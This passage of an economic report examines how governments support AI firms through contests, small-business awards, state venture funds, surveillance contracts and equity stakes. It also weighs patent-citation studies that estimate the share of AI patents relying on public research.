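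The plan for a general royalty share seems to have stalled, and the government does not appear to have adopted one. In February 2026 Lutnick told a Senate hearing that he would not pursue a separate proposal to charge all patent holders based on the value of their patents (IPWatchdog, 2026, *Lutnick Tells Coons He Will Not 'Harm Innovation' With Patent Tax Proposal*). Three days later, universities were still worried about both the royalty share and the wording in NIST's call (Ritti, 2026, *Royalty share proposal, NIST language rattle universities, research institutions*). In July a planned rewrite of federal grant rules left the Act alone (Ritti, 2026, *OMB grant reforms put commercialization pipeline at risk, stakeholders warn*). The debate has since moved to larger schemes. In October Allen (2026), in *Abandoning Bayh-Dole Endangers U.S. Innovation*, argued against suggestions that Washington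 should run its research spending like a venture fund.

Woodson's essay proposes a milder version that would charge companies instead of universities. A start-up would use federally funded patents for free until it had recovered its costs. It would then pay perhaps 5% to 10% of its net profits until the government had received some multiple of its original investment. Only a company with very large sales, for example over $500 million a year, would pay more, perhaps 20% of profits. All payments would stop when the patents expired. This is a fairly good answer to Arrow's objection to charging for knowledge, because a struggling firm pays nothing. Google would have owed money under this plan while the PageRank patent lasted. Databricks would probably have owed nothing, because it was built on free software, and the same is true of nearly every leading AI developer.

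## The state as customer, investor and supplier of data

Governments also help AI companies without going through universities, by offering prizes, buying software, sharing data and taking equity. The officials involved know which company is benefiting and can set terms, which isn't possible when a company reads a published paper.

### The self-driving contests

In 2004 DARPA offered $1 million for the self-driving vehicle that finished a 142-mile course across the Mojave Desert fastest, in less than ten hours. Fifteen vehicles started, and the best, from Carnegie Mellon, covered about seven miles. DARPA awarded no prize and the next day announced a second race. In 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and Stanford's won $2 million, according to DARPA (2014). The 2007 contest took place in a mock town with moving traffic, and six of the eleven finalists completed it. Carnegie Mellon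 won $2 million, Stanford $1 million and Virginia Tech $500,000, according to MIT Technology Review's *Champion Robot Car Declared* (2007).

The prizes totalled $5.5 million. Running the contests cost more, and the 2007 race alone had a budget of about $30 million, according to New Equipment Digest (2017). But the contests also drew in private money, because teams found their own sponsors, including General Motors at Carnegie Mellon. Prizes work well when anyone can check the result. Anyone can see whether a car has reached the finish, whereas ARPA and its speech researchers disagreed in 1976 about whether their programme had succeeded.

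Larry Page, Google's co-founder, flew in to watch the 2007 race. Two years later he asked Sebastian Thrun, a leader of the Stanford team, to put together a group at Google to build a self-driving car, and Thrun's first five recruits were all veterans of that race. Their project became Waymo. Shift Magazine's *Self-Driving DNA* (2019) lists eleven companies with roots in the contests, including these six:

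| Company | Link to the contests | Later history |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Thrun, Stanford | Runs driverless taxis in several American cities |
| Aurora | Chris Urmson, Carnegie Mellon | Listed its shares in 2021 |
| Argo AI | Bryan Salesky, Carnegie Mellon | Ford and Volkswagen closed it in 2022 |
| Zoox | Jesse Levinson, Stanford | Amazon bought it in 2020 |
| Cruise | Kyle Vogt, an MIT student team | General Motors bought it, then ended its taxi project in 2024 |
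| Nuro | Dave Ferguson, Carnegie Mellon | Still independent |

By 2019 investors valued some of these businesses at billions of dollars, according to The Star's *Self-driving car firms rooted in US government competition* (2019). The list leaves out the many entrants who did not found companies. As Argo and Cruise show, a high valuation also did not guarantee that a company would last.

DARPA's contests probably made self-driving cars arrive sooner, but nobody can say by how much, and DARPA admits that the effects are hard to quantify. Larry Burns, who ran research at General Motors in 2007, told New Equipment Digest that carmakers had expected the technology between 2030 and 2040, and that Google's founders brought it forward by at least a decade. Burns was a consultant to Waymo when he said this, and he was crediting Google's money more than DARPA's. The teams also relied on decades of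 earlier laboratory work, some of it paid for by DARPA's Strategic Computing Program in the 1980s.

The Pentagon wanted driverless vehicles to keep soldiers away from roadside bombs. Congress had set a goal of making a third of the army's ground combat vehicles driverless by 2015, but the army fell far short. The public's return has come mostly through commercial products, and DARPA holds no shares in the companies that sell them.

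### Small awards and the CIA's investor

Since 1982 American law has required agencies with large research budgets to reserve a few per cent for small firms, under the Small Business Innovation Research programme. A firm first gets a small award to test an idea and can then apply for a larger one to develop it. The government takes no equity, and the firm can keep its inventions.

Chowdhury, Link and van Hasselt (2022) studied the Pentagon's AI projects under this programme in *Public Support for Research in Artificial Intelligence*. Because their study is descriptive, it shows what the Pentagon paid for but not what the firms would have done without the awards.

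Better evidence on that question comes from energy research. In *Financing Innovation* (2017), the economist Sabrina Howell compared firms that the Department of Energy had ranked just above and just below its cut-off for funding. Firms on either side were similar, so later differences probably came from the money. A first award of about $150,000 raised a firm's chance of getting venture capital from 10% to 19%. Second awards of about $1 million had little effect. Howell concluded that the first awards helped firms by paying for prototypes, and that the government's approval probably didn't sway investors. An AI start-up that can build a prototype with free software and rented computers may need such an award less than an energy company does.

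The CIA set up In-Q-Tel in 1999 as a non-profit firm that invests public money in start-ups whose products intelligence agencies could use. It usually combines a small investment with a contract to adapt the product. It backed Keyhole, whose mapping software became Google Earth after Google bought the company in 2004. It also put about $2 million into Palantir, a data-analysis company that investors valued at hundreds of billions of dollars by 2025.

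Private investors put far more into Palantir at the start than In-Q-Tel did, so its money was probably not decisive. The CIA may have helped more as an early customer whose analysts tried out the software and asked for changes. Keyhole and Palantir are In-Q-Tel's famous successes, so they are weak evidence of how its typical investment turned out.

### What a police contract gave a Chinese firm

The best evidence that selling to the state can help a company's other business comes from China, where police forces buy facial-recognition software from private firms. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) covers 7,837 facial-recognition firms, 1,095 of which won at least one government contract between 2013 and 2019.

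A police contract gave a firm money and access to data, such as video from street cameras and sometimes pictures labelled with people's names. In 2018, one police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million images of faces. A firm could use such images to train a program that follows a person from camera to camera, then adapt it for shops that want to track their customers.

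A contract could also crowd out a firm's own commercial work, since engineers who are busy with police software can't write software for shops at the same time. But the same data, such as images, can help to train both products.

Beraja and colleagues compared firms whose first contract came from the police with one another, rather than with firms that had won no contracts, because contract winners were older and had already released more software. They called a contract data-rich if local authorities had bought more than the median number of modern surveillance cameras per resident by its date, and data-scarce if they had bought fewer. Of these firms, 387 began with a data-rich contract and 532 with a data-scarce one. Both groups gained a police customer, but the first group probably had much more video to learn from.

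They then counted the products that each firm entered in China's official software register, and used a neural network to sort them by intended customer. The effect of the extra data is the difference between two changes:

extra products from data = (increase after a data-rich contract) − (increase after a data-scarce contract)

Over three years, firms with data-scarce contracts released about 5.8 more commercial products than expected from their own earlier record and the industry's general trend, while firms with data-rich contracts released about 7.7 more. The difference of about 1.9 products equals 20% of what the firms had released before their contracts. Releases of government software also rose, by 2.9 more products in the data-rich group than in the data-scarce group, so the extra police work did not crowd out the commercial work.

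The estimated gap of 1.9 is uncertain, with a plausible range of roughly 0.8 to 2.9. The gap was about 1.0 after one year, fell to 0.5 after eighteen months, and then rose towards 1.9. The increase after data-scarce contracts was three quarters as large as the increase after data-rich ones. Some of this shared increase may have occurred because growing firms were winning contracts, so it can't all be credited to the state.

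Beraja and colleagues checked whether the gap arose because data-rich contracts came from richer cities or went to firms with better political connections. The gap was much the same after they allowed for local income and the value of each contract. It also remained when they left out Beijing and Shanghai, and when they left out contracts in a firm's home province, where its connections would be strongest. The two groups of firms had released software at similar rates before their contracts.

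The study's measurements are its weaker part. The number of cameras measures how much video the police could collect, not how much a firm received. The neural network correctly identified the intended customer in only about 72% of test cases. Counting products also does not measure how well they sold, although firms that released more software had higher market values.

The study does not estimate the value of lost privacy. An earlier version, *Data-intensive innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2021), concluded that giving firms government data may be justified if the data are very useful for several purposes and citizens have limited concerns about privacy. The Chinese police did not collect their video to help industry. *AI-tocracy*, by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, found that local governments bought more facial recognition after unrest in their area, so the commercial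 gain was partly a by-product of political control.

### Where Chinese state venture money went

China's national and local governments also run venture capital funds, which they finance from taxes, land sales, and contributions by state-owned companies and banks. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) identified 1,863 of these funds, which put $184 billion into 9,623 AI firms between 2000 and 2023. Zhipu, which came out of Tsinghua University, also has local governments among its investors.

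The $184 billion probably overstates the investment in AI as most people understand it. The researchers counted a company as an AI firm if its official registration mentioned any term on a list that included "big data", "robotics" and "automation". About 80% of the deals passed through other funds before reaching a company, and the researchers had to trace ownership through up to four layers.

Private venture funds cluster in the rich coastal provinces. Government funds are spread more evenly, and poorer provinces have more of them than one would expect from their number of AI firms. Local governments partly fill a gap that private investors leave, though many of them must invest locally whether or not good companies are available.

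At the time of investment, the average firm backed by private funds had produced three times as much software as the average firm backed by government funds. By the end of 2023, the government-backed firms had increased their software output by about 500%. Their output grew faster than that of the privately backed firms, but the privately backed firms still produced more in total.

A firm that starts small can have a higher growth rate while adding fewer products. In an invented example, a government-backed firm that goes from 2 products to 12 grows by 500%, while a privately backed firm that goes from 6 to 30 grows by 400% but adds 24 products rather than 10. The government-backed firms also outperformed similar firms that received no venture money. This counts against the idea that the funds merely wasted money on favourites, but officials may have chosen firms they knew were about to grow.

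Of the 4,115 AI firms that received both government and private investment, 71% received government money first. Beraja, Peng and colleagues think that government investment signals to private investors which firms official policy will favour, which is otherwise hard to predict. Private money was more likely to follow when a government fund had chosen the firm directly than when the government money came through another fund. This link was strongest for firms that had produced little software, as one would expect if investors were looking for a signal.

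State investors may instead come first because public money has crowded more professional investors out of the early rounds. *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (2025), which drew on interviews with experts on Chinese AI, warns that plentiful public money can push these investors into later rounds, when good companies are easier to recognise. The order of investments can't show whether public money attracted other investors or displaced them.

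The 71% figure also excludes the 5,508 government-backed AI firms, 57% of the total, that had received no private venture money by 2023. Judging whether this is a poor result would require knowing how often private investors back similar firms that the state has not backed. *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre, concludes that it is still unclear whether the benefits justify the cost.

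### How well governments choose

Liu, Moshirian and colleagues collected 188 national AI policies from 42 countries, ranging from research grants to public supercomputers, and about 1.6 million AI patent filings from 2006 to 2019. Their paper, *Innovation Policy and Inventors' Productivity* (available from Tsinghua University's finance school), compares inventors in countries that had adopted a first AI policy with those in countries that had not yet done so.

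After a policy began, inventors filed an estimated 9.1% fewer AI patents than they would have without it. Their output still grew, but more slowly than elsewhere. Their patents also received about 30% fewer citations each from later patents.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to riskier research. After a policy began, inventors' patents were less similar to earlier patents. Such novel patents took longer to develop and were more likely to receive no citations, but they were also slightly more likely to be among the most cited. Governments tended to support novel projects and prominent inventors, but they often missed the projects that had the highest impact and backed some that had very little. Private investors miss many winners too, which fits Nelson's point that nobody knows in advance where a discovery will be useful.

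The 9.1% is less convincing as a measure of harm. The study treats a robotics programme launched in 2011 as the start of American AI policy, but that programme was small compared with the country's existing research spending. China's national AI plan dates from 2017, and its patent filings were rising rapidly before then. If China was a comparison country until 2017, part of the American shortfall may reflect the boom in Chinese patents.

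Evgenidis, Fasianos and Papapanagiotou (2025) reached a more favourable result for the EU and Britain in *Can Public R&D Drive AI Innovation?*, a working paper from the Greek think tank ELIAMEP. They found that a region that received 10% more public research money produced 2.7% more AI patents per resident. The money funded all kinds of research, so the AI patents were only part of its output.

Governments may send research money to regions that are already inventive, so a simple comparison would not prove much. Evgenidis and colleagues therefore used changes in national defence research spending, which mostly follow wars and threats, not a region's prospects in AI. They estimated each region's exposure to these changes from the industries that employed its people before the study began. Any rise in patents that accompanied this part of the spending was probably a result of it.

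The method assumes that defence spending affects AI patents only through research. But when governments spend more on defence research, they often buy more equipment too, and the new orders could lead local firms to invent more. Some of the 2.7% may therefore come from government purchases rather than research.

Liu and colleagues examine national policies and output per inventor, while the European study examines research money and patents per resident. More money could attract additional inventors while each of them files fewer patents. That doesn't fully reconcile the results, because Liu and colleagues also found that total AI patents fell behind in countries with AI policies. The European estimate seems more useful to a government deciding how much to spend, because it is based on research money rather than the announcement of a strategy.

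### Washington takes shares

The United States has traditionally given companies grants, loans and contracts without asking for equity. This changed in 2025. In July the Pentagon invested $400 million in MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company. In August the government agreed to buy 9.9% of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion, or $20.47 a share. It also took a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which gives it a veto over some decisions but no part of the profits. *US Government AI Investment, $8.9 B Intel Deal and Quantum Stakes*, from the commercial research site Enki AI, also lists stakes in quantum computing and describes a shift from young firms to large, established ones.

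According to Intel's announcement, the $8.9 billion was money that the government had already awarded to the company but not yet paid, including $5.7 billion in grants for chip factories. Shares are a better deal for taxpayers than a gift of the same size, but the government also gave up its right to reclaim an earlier $2.2 billion in grants or to share in the profits from the projects they supported, and it received no seat on the board. By the end of 2025, Intel's shares traded well above the purchase price, so taxpayers had made a gain on paper, though this does not show whether Intel needed public money.

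Steven Kaplan, a professor at the University of Chicago's business school, expects investments like these to go badly because governments usually lack the best information, politics affects their choices, and officials are not paid for results. He gives these reasons in Varney's *When Uncle Sam Turns Venture Capitalist, What Could Go Wrong?* (2026), a RealClearInvestigations article. Its main example is Ascend Elements, a battery recycler that went bankrupt in April 2026 and cost taxpayers nearly $320 million. Another example is Solyndra, a solar-panel maker that failed after receiving $535 million in federal support.

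These failures are poor evidence against taking shares, because the state did not support either firm by buying them. An investor who holds shares in many firms can cover the losses with a few large gains, but a lender gets back only the loan and interest. In 2010 the Department of Energy, which had backed Solyndra, lent $465 million to the carmaker Tesla. Tesla repaid the loan early, and taxpayers gained nothing from the enormous rise in its share price. Varney reviewed $1.68 billion of energy grants and found none of the glaring political connections that had turned up in another federal programme.

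Kaplan's points about information and incentives are harder to answer. A government that owns part of Intel also has a reason to favour the company over rivals when buying chips or setting trade rules. Nelson and Arrow's case for public funding does not obviously apply, since Intel is a large listed company that can sell shares to private investors. The better argument for the Intel stake is national security, because few companies can make advanced chips. Proposals for public stakes in AI laboratories are based instead on an argument about who should share the gains from AI.

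### Where the state is a smaller customer

Beraja, Peng and colleagues estimate that China's governments spend about $5.6 billion a year on AI products and services. Few states buy AI on that scale, and even fewer also carry out so much surveillance. Some of the results from China should still hold elsewhere.

The data finding should carry over wherever a government holds information that companies can't get otherwise. It depends on one set of data being useful for several products, which is as true of medical scans in Denmark as of street video in China. Li Keqiang, then China's premier, said in 2019 that government agencies controlled 80% of the country's data. In Western countries private companies hold a much larger share, and privacy law often forbids contractors to reuse public data for their own products. The effect is therefore likely to be smaller overall there and to show up in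 fields such as health and mapping.

A state can supply data without being a big customer. The economist Abhishek Nagaraj found that maps from America's public Landsat satellites increased gold discoveries and encouraged new companies to start looking for gold. Anyone could use the maps, whereas a police contract gives the data to one firm. Beraja and colleagues point out that exclusive access could discourage new competitors, and open data avoid this danger. But open release is rarely acceptable for data about people, so a contract with strict limits may be the only option.

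Contests and small awards should also work in other countries because they cost little, but keeping the benefits at home is harder. The 2007 contest led to an industry partly because Google had the money to hire the competitors. If a small country ran such a contest, its winners might take jobs in California, although the world would still gain the technology.

The results for Chinese venture funds are the least likely to apply elsewhere. If private investors followed the state because they couldn't predict its policies, they would learn much less from a government investment in a country with open and stable rules. Places such as London already have many private funds looking for AI firms, so public money there is more likely to crowd them out. Poorer regions with few investors are more like inland China. Bai, Bernstein and colleagues (2021), in *The Dance Between Government and Private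 Investors*, found that governments around the world work with private investors more often where the government is effective and the local venture market is well developed, usually by investing alongside them or requiring private money to match public money. Matching may help with Kaplan's problem of poor information, since investors with their own money at risk must also want the deal, but it works badly where there are no private investors to match.

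## Tracing AI patents back to public money

Patents give a much broader measure of how much AI relies on public research than a few well-documented companies or a dozen famous papers can. Each patent cites earlier patents, and often scientific papers, that are relevant to the invention, and economists treat these citations as signs of borrowed knowledge. Researchers who trace them have estimated the share of AI patents linked to public money at anywhere from about 3% to 52%, mostly because they differ in which links and which patents they count.

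### Three ways for a patent to count

The best-known method comes from Fleming, Greene and colleagues, who published it in the journal Science in 2019. They count a US patent as relying on federal research if it meets any one of three conditions:

- The government owns the patent.
- The patent acknowledges government support, normally in the interest statement that the Bayh-Dole Act requires.
- The patent cites an earlier patent or a scientific paper that meets either of the other conditions.

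Three invented patents show how the test works.

| Invented patent | Owner | Interest statement | What it cites | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that reads X-rays | A university | Names the National Institutes of Health | Two company patents | Counts, because of the statement |
| Program that transcribes phone calls | A start-up | None | 30 sources, one of them a paper funded by NSF | Counts, because of that paper |
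| Camera that counts shoppers | A large company | None | One company patent, which cites a paper funded by DARPA | Does not count |

A patent owned by the Navy would count no matter what it cited. The camera patent also draws on public research, but through an intermediate step. Fleming and colleagues leave out such indirect links, which is partly why they call their measure conservative.

In another way, the test is generous. It counts the transcription patent in full because of one source out of 30. If 2% of all the documents a patent might cite had federal support, a patent that cited 20 documents at random would have a 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, chance of citing at least one federally supported document. Inventors don't cite at random, and Fleming and colleagues found that longer lists of citations do not explain the rise in their figures. But the size of the share still depends on how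 many sources patents cite.

Among US patents by American inventors, the share relying on federal research passed 10% in 1975 and 20% in 1997, according to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2020). It peaked at 30.0% in 2011 and was 28.2% in 2017. However, only 9.9% of the earlier patents that the average patent cited in 2017 were federally supported, so the typical patent relied on public research much less than the 28.2% share might suggest.

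Between 1976 and 2016, 34.6% of patents from venture-backed companies relied on federal research, compared with 21.7% of all corporate patents. Fleming and colleagues suggest this is because young firms can't afford much research of their own. But the figures cover every technology, and venture investors put a lot of money into biotechnology, where patents cite many papers funded by the National Institutes of Health. Part of the gap may therefore come from the industries that investors choose.

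Some of the benefit went abroad. In 2017, 12.4% of the US patents granted to foreign inventors relied on American federal research.

The long rise in the share of patents relying on federal research came from citations to that research, because the share funded directly fell. In *The Government Patent Register*, Gross and Sampat (2024) estimate that the government funded about 11% of the inventions patented in the United States during the Second World War, 5% to 6% in the 1950s and only about 2% by 1990. They also found a card index in the National Archives in which the patent office had recorded the government's rights in patents. It lists tens of thousands of mid-century patents whose printed text never mentions public money. The share relying on federal research was therefore higher in the 1950s and 1960s than Fleming and colleagues thought, and it rose less steeply afterwards.

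### Direct funding of AI patents

*The direction of technical change in AI* (Iori, Martinelli and Mina, 2021) applied the two direct conditions to 114,670 AI patents that the US patent office granted between 1976 and 2019. Government bodies owned 929 of them, and 3,597 carried an interest statement. Together, these groups make up at most 3.9% of the total. Some patents fell into both, and the size of a sample that the researchers used later implies about 3,930 different patents, or 3.4%.

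The Pentagon was by far the largest funder. The Navy alone owned 370 of the 929 government patents, and the Army and Air Force owned another 215. The Pentagon appeared in 46% of the interest statements, compared with 17% for the health department and 13% each for NSF and the Department of Energy. These shares are approximate, because a fifth of the statements named only "the United States Government". NSF is one of the main public funders of AI research at universities, and its share may be small because much of the work it funds ends in papers rather than patents.

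Some recipients of federal money leave the government interest statement out of their patents. Gross and Sampat cite a 1997 patent owned by the defence firm Lockheed Martin whose printed text mentions no government interest, although the card index shows that the Pentagon held a licence. Interest statements appear on 82% of the patents since 1976 that Gross and Sampat could link to government money, and records of government ownership identify another 11%. If AI patents follow the same pattern, including the remaining 7% would raise the direct share from 3.4% to only about 3.7%. Patents that nobody reported anywhere would raise it further, but nobody knows how many there are.

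Missing statements therefore explain little of the gap between small and large estimates of public support. Iori and colleagues found that 27.8% of the AI patents cited a government-funded patent, about eight times the share with direct funding. A similar gap appears for grants from the National Institutes of Health.

### Measuring influence through chains of citations

A small group of patents could still have had a large effect on later inventions. Economists usually measure a patent's importance by how often later patents cite it, but this misses a patent that leads to one important invention, which then leads to hundreds more. Iori and colleagues therefore counted the chains of citations that pass through each patent. In this invented network, the arrows run from earlier patents to the later ones that cite them:

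```
A ──┐               ┌──> E
    ├──> C ───> D ──┼──> F
B ──┘               └──> G

               ┌──> I
          H ───┼──> J
               └──> K
```

The number of chains through patent C is the number of routes to it from the oldest patents multiplied by the number of routes from it to the newest.

| Patent | Times cited | Routes in | Routes out | Chains through it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
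| C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| H | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

C has only one citation and H has three, but twice as many chains pass through C. Iori and colleagues give two real examples, patents from Bell Laboratories and IBM on recognising speech with hidden Markov models. Later patents cited each of them fewer than 200 times in 30 years, although the method transformed the field.

The real network has 514,599 patents, including older ones outside AI that the AI patents cite, and about 3.2 × 10¹⁹ citation chains. The densest part traces speech recognition from Bell Laboratories and the Japanese company NEC in the 1970s to Siri and Amazon's Echo. Nearly all the patents along it belong to companies. One of these companies is Dragon Systems, which James Baker founded with Janet Baker after training in DARPA's speech programme. Public money therefore also reached this chain through a person,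 and the citations do not record that link.

Publicly funded patents had about 3.2 times as many chains through them as other patents in the same technical field and at the same stage of the network, after allowing for the number of inventors and legal claims. The ratio was about 2.6 for patents with interest statements and 9.7 for patents owned by government bodies.

These ratios are small next to the variation among patents. Two patents alike in all these respects commonly differ in chain count by a factor of more than 1,000. If the differences followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a funded patent would have more chains than a similar unfunded one only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if funding made no difference. Public funding was associated with greater influence on average, but it is a poor predictor of any single patent's influence.

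### Did the money cause the influence?

Agencies may have funded the fields that were about to grow. Iori and colleagues tried to account for this in two ways. First, they paired each funded patent with an unfunded one from a similar field and stage of the network. After pairing, funded patents had about 3.9 times as many chains as unfunded ones, a slightly higher ratio than before. Pairing can't remove differences that the data don't record, such as inventors' talent.

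In the paired comparison, patents owned by American universities had less influence than others. The difference almost exactly offset the gain from public funding, so a publicly funded university patent had about as much influence as an unfunded company patent. The result for universities is not settled, because their patents were at least as influential as others in the comparison that covered all the patents.

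The other approach uses defence research as an instrumental variable, as Evgenidis and colleagues did for European regions. Iori and colleagues counted the defence-related patents from a year earlier in the same technical field, and used only the part of public funding that rose and fell with that number.

This approach gives results too large to believe. Even the smallest estimate has public funding multiplying the number of chains through a patent by about 10²⁰, a factor larger than the total number of chains in the network. Defence patents are probably linked to influence in some other way, for instance because military and commercial work both grow in busy fields. The estimated effect is also positive, but it adds almost nothing to the evidence from the pairs.

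The choice of measure matters even more. When Iori and colleagues repeated the tests with ordinary citation counts, publicly funded patents generally had fewer citations than others, which would make them less important than average by that measure. They argue that citation counts miss influence that takes decades to build up, which is a fair point about hidden Markov models. But counting chains of citations gives an enormous score to a minor patent that happens to lie upstream of a crowded field, because the number of chains multiplies.

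Fleming and colleagues found that corporate patents that relied on federal research were cited more than other corporate patents. Those granted in 2010 received an average of 6.33 citations over the next five years, compared with 4.42 for the others. The two results don't conflict, because Fleming and colleagues mostly studied companies that built on public research, while Iori and colleagues studied the public research itself.

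### Why the advantage faded

The influence of public funding was greatest in the early stages of the field. Iori and colleagues measured how early a patent came by counting the steps in the longest chain of citations back from it. At the start of the network, funded patents had about 7 times as many citation chains as unfunded ones at the same stage. The ratio fell to 3.7 after 10 steps and 2.0 after 20, and the advantage was gone after 30.

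They conclude that public money mattered most while AI was risky and far from the market, and that its effect weakened as private incentives took over. This fits Nelson and Arrow's argument and the growth in companies' own AI research. But the study doesn't measure private incentives, so other explanations are possible. For example, university researchers may have put more of their best work in later years into papers and free software, which these chains leave out.

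The fading also came mainly from patents that government bodies owned. When the researchers estimated the two kinds of funding together, the advantage of patents with interest statements hardly changed over time, though it did fade in the matched pairs. The evidence that early Navy and NASA inventions were unusually influential is therefore stronger than the evidence that grants to universities and contractors became less useful.

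### Who cites university patents in America and China

In *AI Patents in the United States and China*, Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026) examined who cites whom among AI patents in the two countries. They concluded that other universities are the main users of American university patents, while private Chinese firms draw heavily on universities and state-owned companies, though their figures support only part of this.

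They started with the share of one group's citations that goes to another group, and divided it by the cited group's share of all patents:

citation rate = (share of citations going to the group) ÷ (group's share of all patents)

They then scaled each citing group's rates to add up to 1. With two groups, companies and universities (including other research institutions), a score of 0.5 means the citing group has no preference.

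American companies scored 0.475 for citing universities and 0.525 for citing other companies. These scores adjust for the small number of university patents, so they mean that companies cited a university patent about 90% as readily as a company patent, not that 47.5% of their citations went to universities. American universities scored 0.898 for citing other universities, which shows a strong preference for each other's patents. That score covers only the citations universities make, so it does not show who cites university patents.

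An example shows how different these can be. Suppose that universities own 5 of every 100 AI patents, which is realistic, and that each patent makes ten citations. The scores then imply the following:

| Citing patents | Citations to university patents | Citations to company patents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 university patents | 16 | 34 |
| 95 company patents | 43 | 907 |

University patents receive 59 citations, 43 of them (73%) from companies. That share would be about 80% if universities owned 3% of the patents and about 62% if they owned 10%. Companies therefore probably make most of the citations that American university patents receive, because they own so many more patents. Universities also mainly cite companies, though far less than you would expect from the number of company patents.

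The Chinese figures need a different yardstick, because Fang and colleagues divided Chinese patent owners into three groups.

| Who private Chinese firms cite | Score for AI patents | Score if they had no preference |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and research institutions | 0.212 | 0.333 |
| State-owned companies | 0.321 | 0.333 |
| Other private firms | 0.467 | 0.333 |

Private Chinese firms prefer to build on other private firms' inventions. Fang and colleagues conclude that these firms are more likely to build on state inventions, because the scores for universities and state-owned companies add up to 0.533, compared with 0.467 for private firms. But two groups out of three would total 0.667 if private firms had no preference. Private Chinese firms cite a university patent only about 45% as readily as one from another private firm, half the American rate.

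The evidence for other parts of the argument is stronger. Chinese universities cite companies more readily than American universities do. Private Chinese firms also cite state-owned companies almost as often as the number of patents would predict, which weakens the view that state bodies file worthless patents to collect subsidies.

None of this directly measures public funding, because Fang and colleagues sorted patents by type of owner. An American university may be private and may have done the work with a company's money, and a state-owned Chinese company such as State Grid may pay for research with revenue from its customers.

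### What counts as an AI patent

Neither the American nor the Chinese patent office has an official category for AI, so every study has to make its own list of AI patents. *Measuring artificial intelligence* (Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of doing this for US patents granted between 1990 and 2019. One comes from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents.

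| How the method finds AI patents | Patents found | Publicly supported, 1990–1999 | Publicly supported, 2010–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words such as "neural network" | 54,145 | 31% | 33% |
| Citations of scientific papers | 178,004 | 39% | 52% |
| WIPO's mix of words and technical categories | 158,652 | 29% | 28% |
| A program trained by the US patent office | 595,047 | 21% | 22% |

Together the four methods found about 732,000 patents, but only 10,062 (1.4%) appeared on all four lists. That percentage slightly overstates the disagreement, because the shortest list contained no more than 7% of the total and the overlap could not be larger than that. Even so, fewer than one in five patents on the shortest list appeared on all the others.

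The share of AI patents with public support in the 2010s ranges from 22% to 52% across four methods of identifying them. These figures are much too high to cover direct funding alone, so they presumably include patents that cite public research. The 52% figure is partly circular because its method selects patents for citing scientific papers, and citing a paper is one of the main ways a patent counts as publicly supported. Only this method shows a large rise since the 1990s, and under the other three the share has hardly changed.

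The patent office's program produces the longest list of AI patents and the lowest share, 22%, and it is the least reliable. Fang and colleagues report that in a test, only 40.5% of the patents it labelled as AI were about AI, and it found only 37.5% of the true AI patents. A newer language model they trained on the same hand-labelled examples scored 97.0% and 91.3% on those two measures. If most of the office's AI patents are ordinary computing patents, the 22% may reflect computing in general more than AI.

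The WIPO method's 28% seems the most useful single figure. Iori and colleagues used a list built mainly on WIPO's rules and found almost the same share, 27.8%. The match must be partly luck, because they counted citations of patents but not of papers. About a quarter to a third is a reasonable summary for AI patents in the 2010s, though it doesn't measure a share of the work or the cost.

### Courtesy citations and missing inventions

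A citation does not prove that the inventor learned anything from the source. Applicants may list a paper to be safe, and patent examiners add sources that the inventor may never have read. Iori and colleagues worried that people might cite government-funded work more because they see the funding as a sign of quality. But publicly funded patents received fewer citations than others, which is some evidence against that bias. The finding doesn't show how many citations reflect real borrowing, or whether the company would have made the invention anyway.

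Gross and Sampat also found that Fleming and colleagues had wrongly recorded some patents as acknowledging public support. Some of these only mentioned the government as a possible customer, and a few stated that it had no rights in the invention.

The larger problem for AI is that patent tracing misses inventions nobody patents. Fleming and colleagues say their method does not cover inventions that companies keep secret or protect by copyright. The method counts Google's PageRank patent because it acknowledges government support. But Berkeley released Spark as free software, so its importance to Databricks would show up only if a patent cited a Spark paper.

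The test also counts only American federal money. It would include a patent that cited the FlashAttention paper, which American agencies supported, but not one that cited only the Montreal paper on attention, which had Canadian public funding, or only the German paper on latent diffusion. AI has founders in Toronto, Montreal and Munich, so the test misses a good deal of the public's contribution.

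All the estimates of the public share stop in 2017 or 2019, before ChatGPT's release. Later figures may be harder to produce, because methods that companies keep secret leave no citations to trace.

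## Testing whether the companies would exist without public research

A citation can link a patent to a publicly funded paper, but it doesn't show what the inventor would have done without the paper. Another group might have published the same idea a year later, or the company might have worked it out itself. Tracing these links also starts from existing companies and patents, so it misses companies that were never founded because a laboratory lost its grant.

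Comparing funded with unfunded research, as Iori and colleagues did for AI patents, has a different weakness. Agencies choose the projects that look most likely to succeed, so those projects might have done better even without public money.

Economists could settle whether the companies would exist without public research if a government gave research money to randomly chosen universities. They would compare how many companies later appeared near those universities and near the others. Governments seldom do this, so economists look for events that come close to random assignment, such as a narrow field's budget collapsing for political reasons, an applicant missing a grant by one place in the ranking, or a change in national spending reaching some regions more than others. Most of the good studies of such events cover energy, medicine or science as a whole, and only a few cover AI.

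### When a field loses its grants

American federal research money reaches universities through hundreds of programmes, each for a narrow field such as cardiovascular disease. Sometimes a programme's budget collapses and recovers a few years later. Babina, He and colleagues (2023), in *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, used these collapses to study what happens to researchers who lose their funding. They linked UMETRICS grant records from 22 universities, covering 2001 to 2017, to tax records, patents and biomedical papers.

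Babina and colleagues looked for programmes whose funding fell by at least 40% in one year and later returned to its old level. They found 61, and another 210 that had never had a cut that large. They then compared about 1,300 researchers who had received more than half their funding from one of the 61 programmes with 16,700 who had relied on the other 210.

If a field were running out of ideas, its funding would probably fall gradually and stay low. A sudden drop that reverses is more likely to come from politics, for example when an agency trims some programmes to cover a shortfall elsewhere. The two groups of researchers had also been on similar paths before the cuts. Afterwards, the affected researchers' spending from federal grants fell by about 28%, and it stayed low even when the programme's budget recovered.

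| What a researcher does in a given year | Average | Change after the cut |
|---|---|---|
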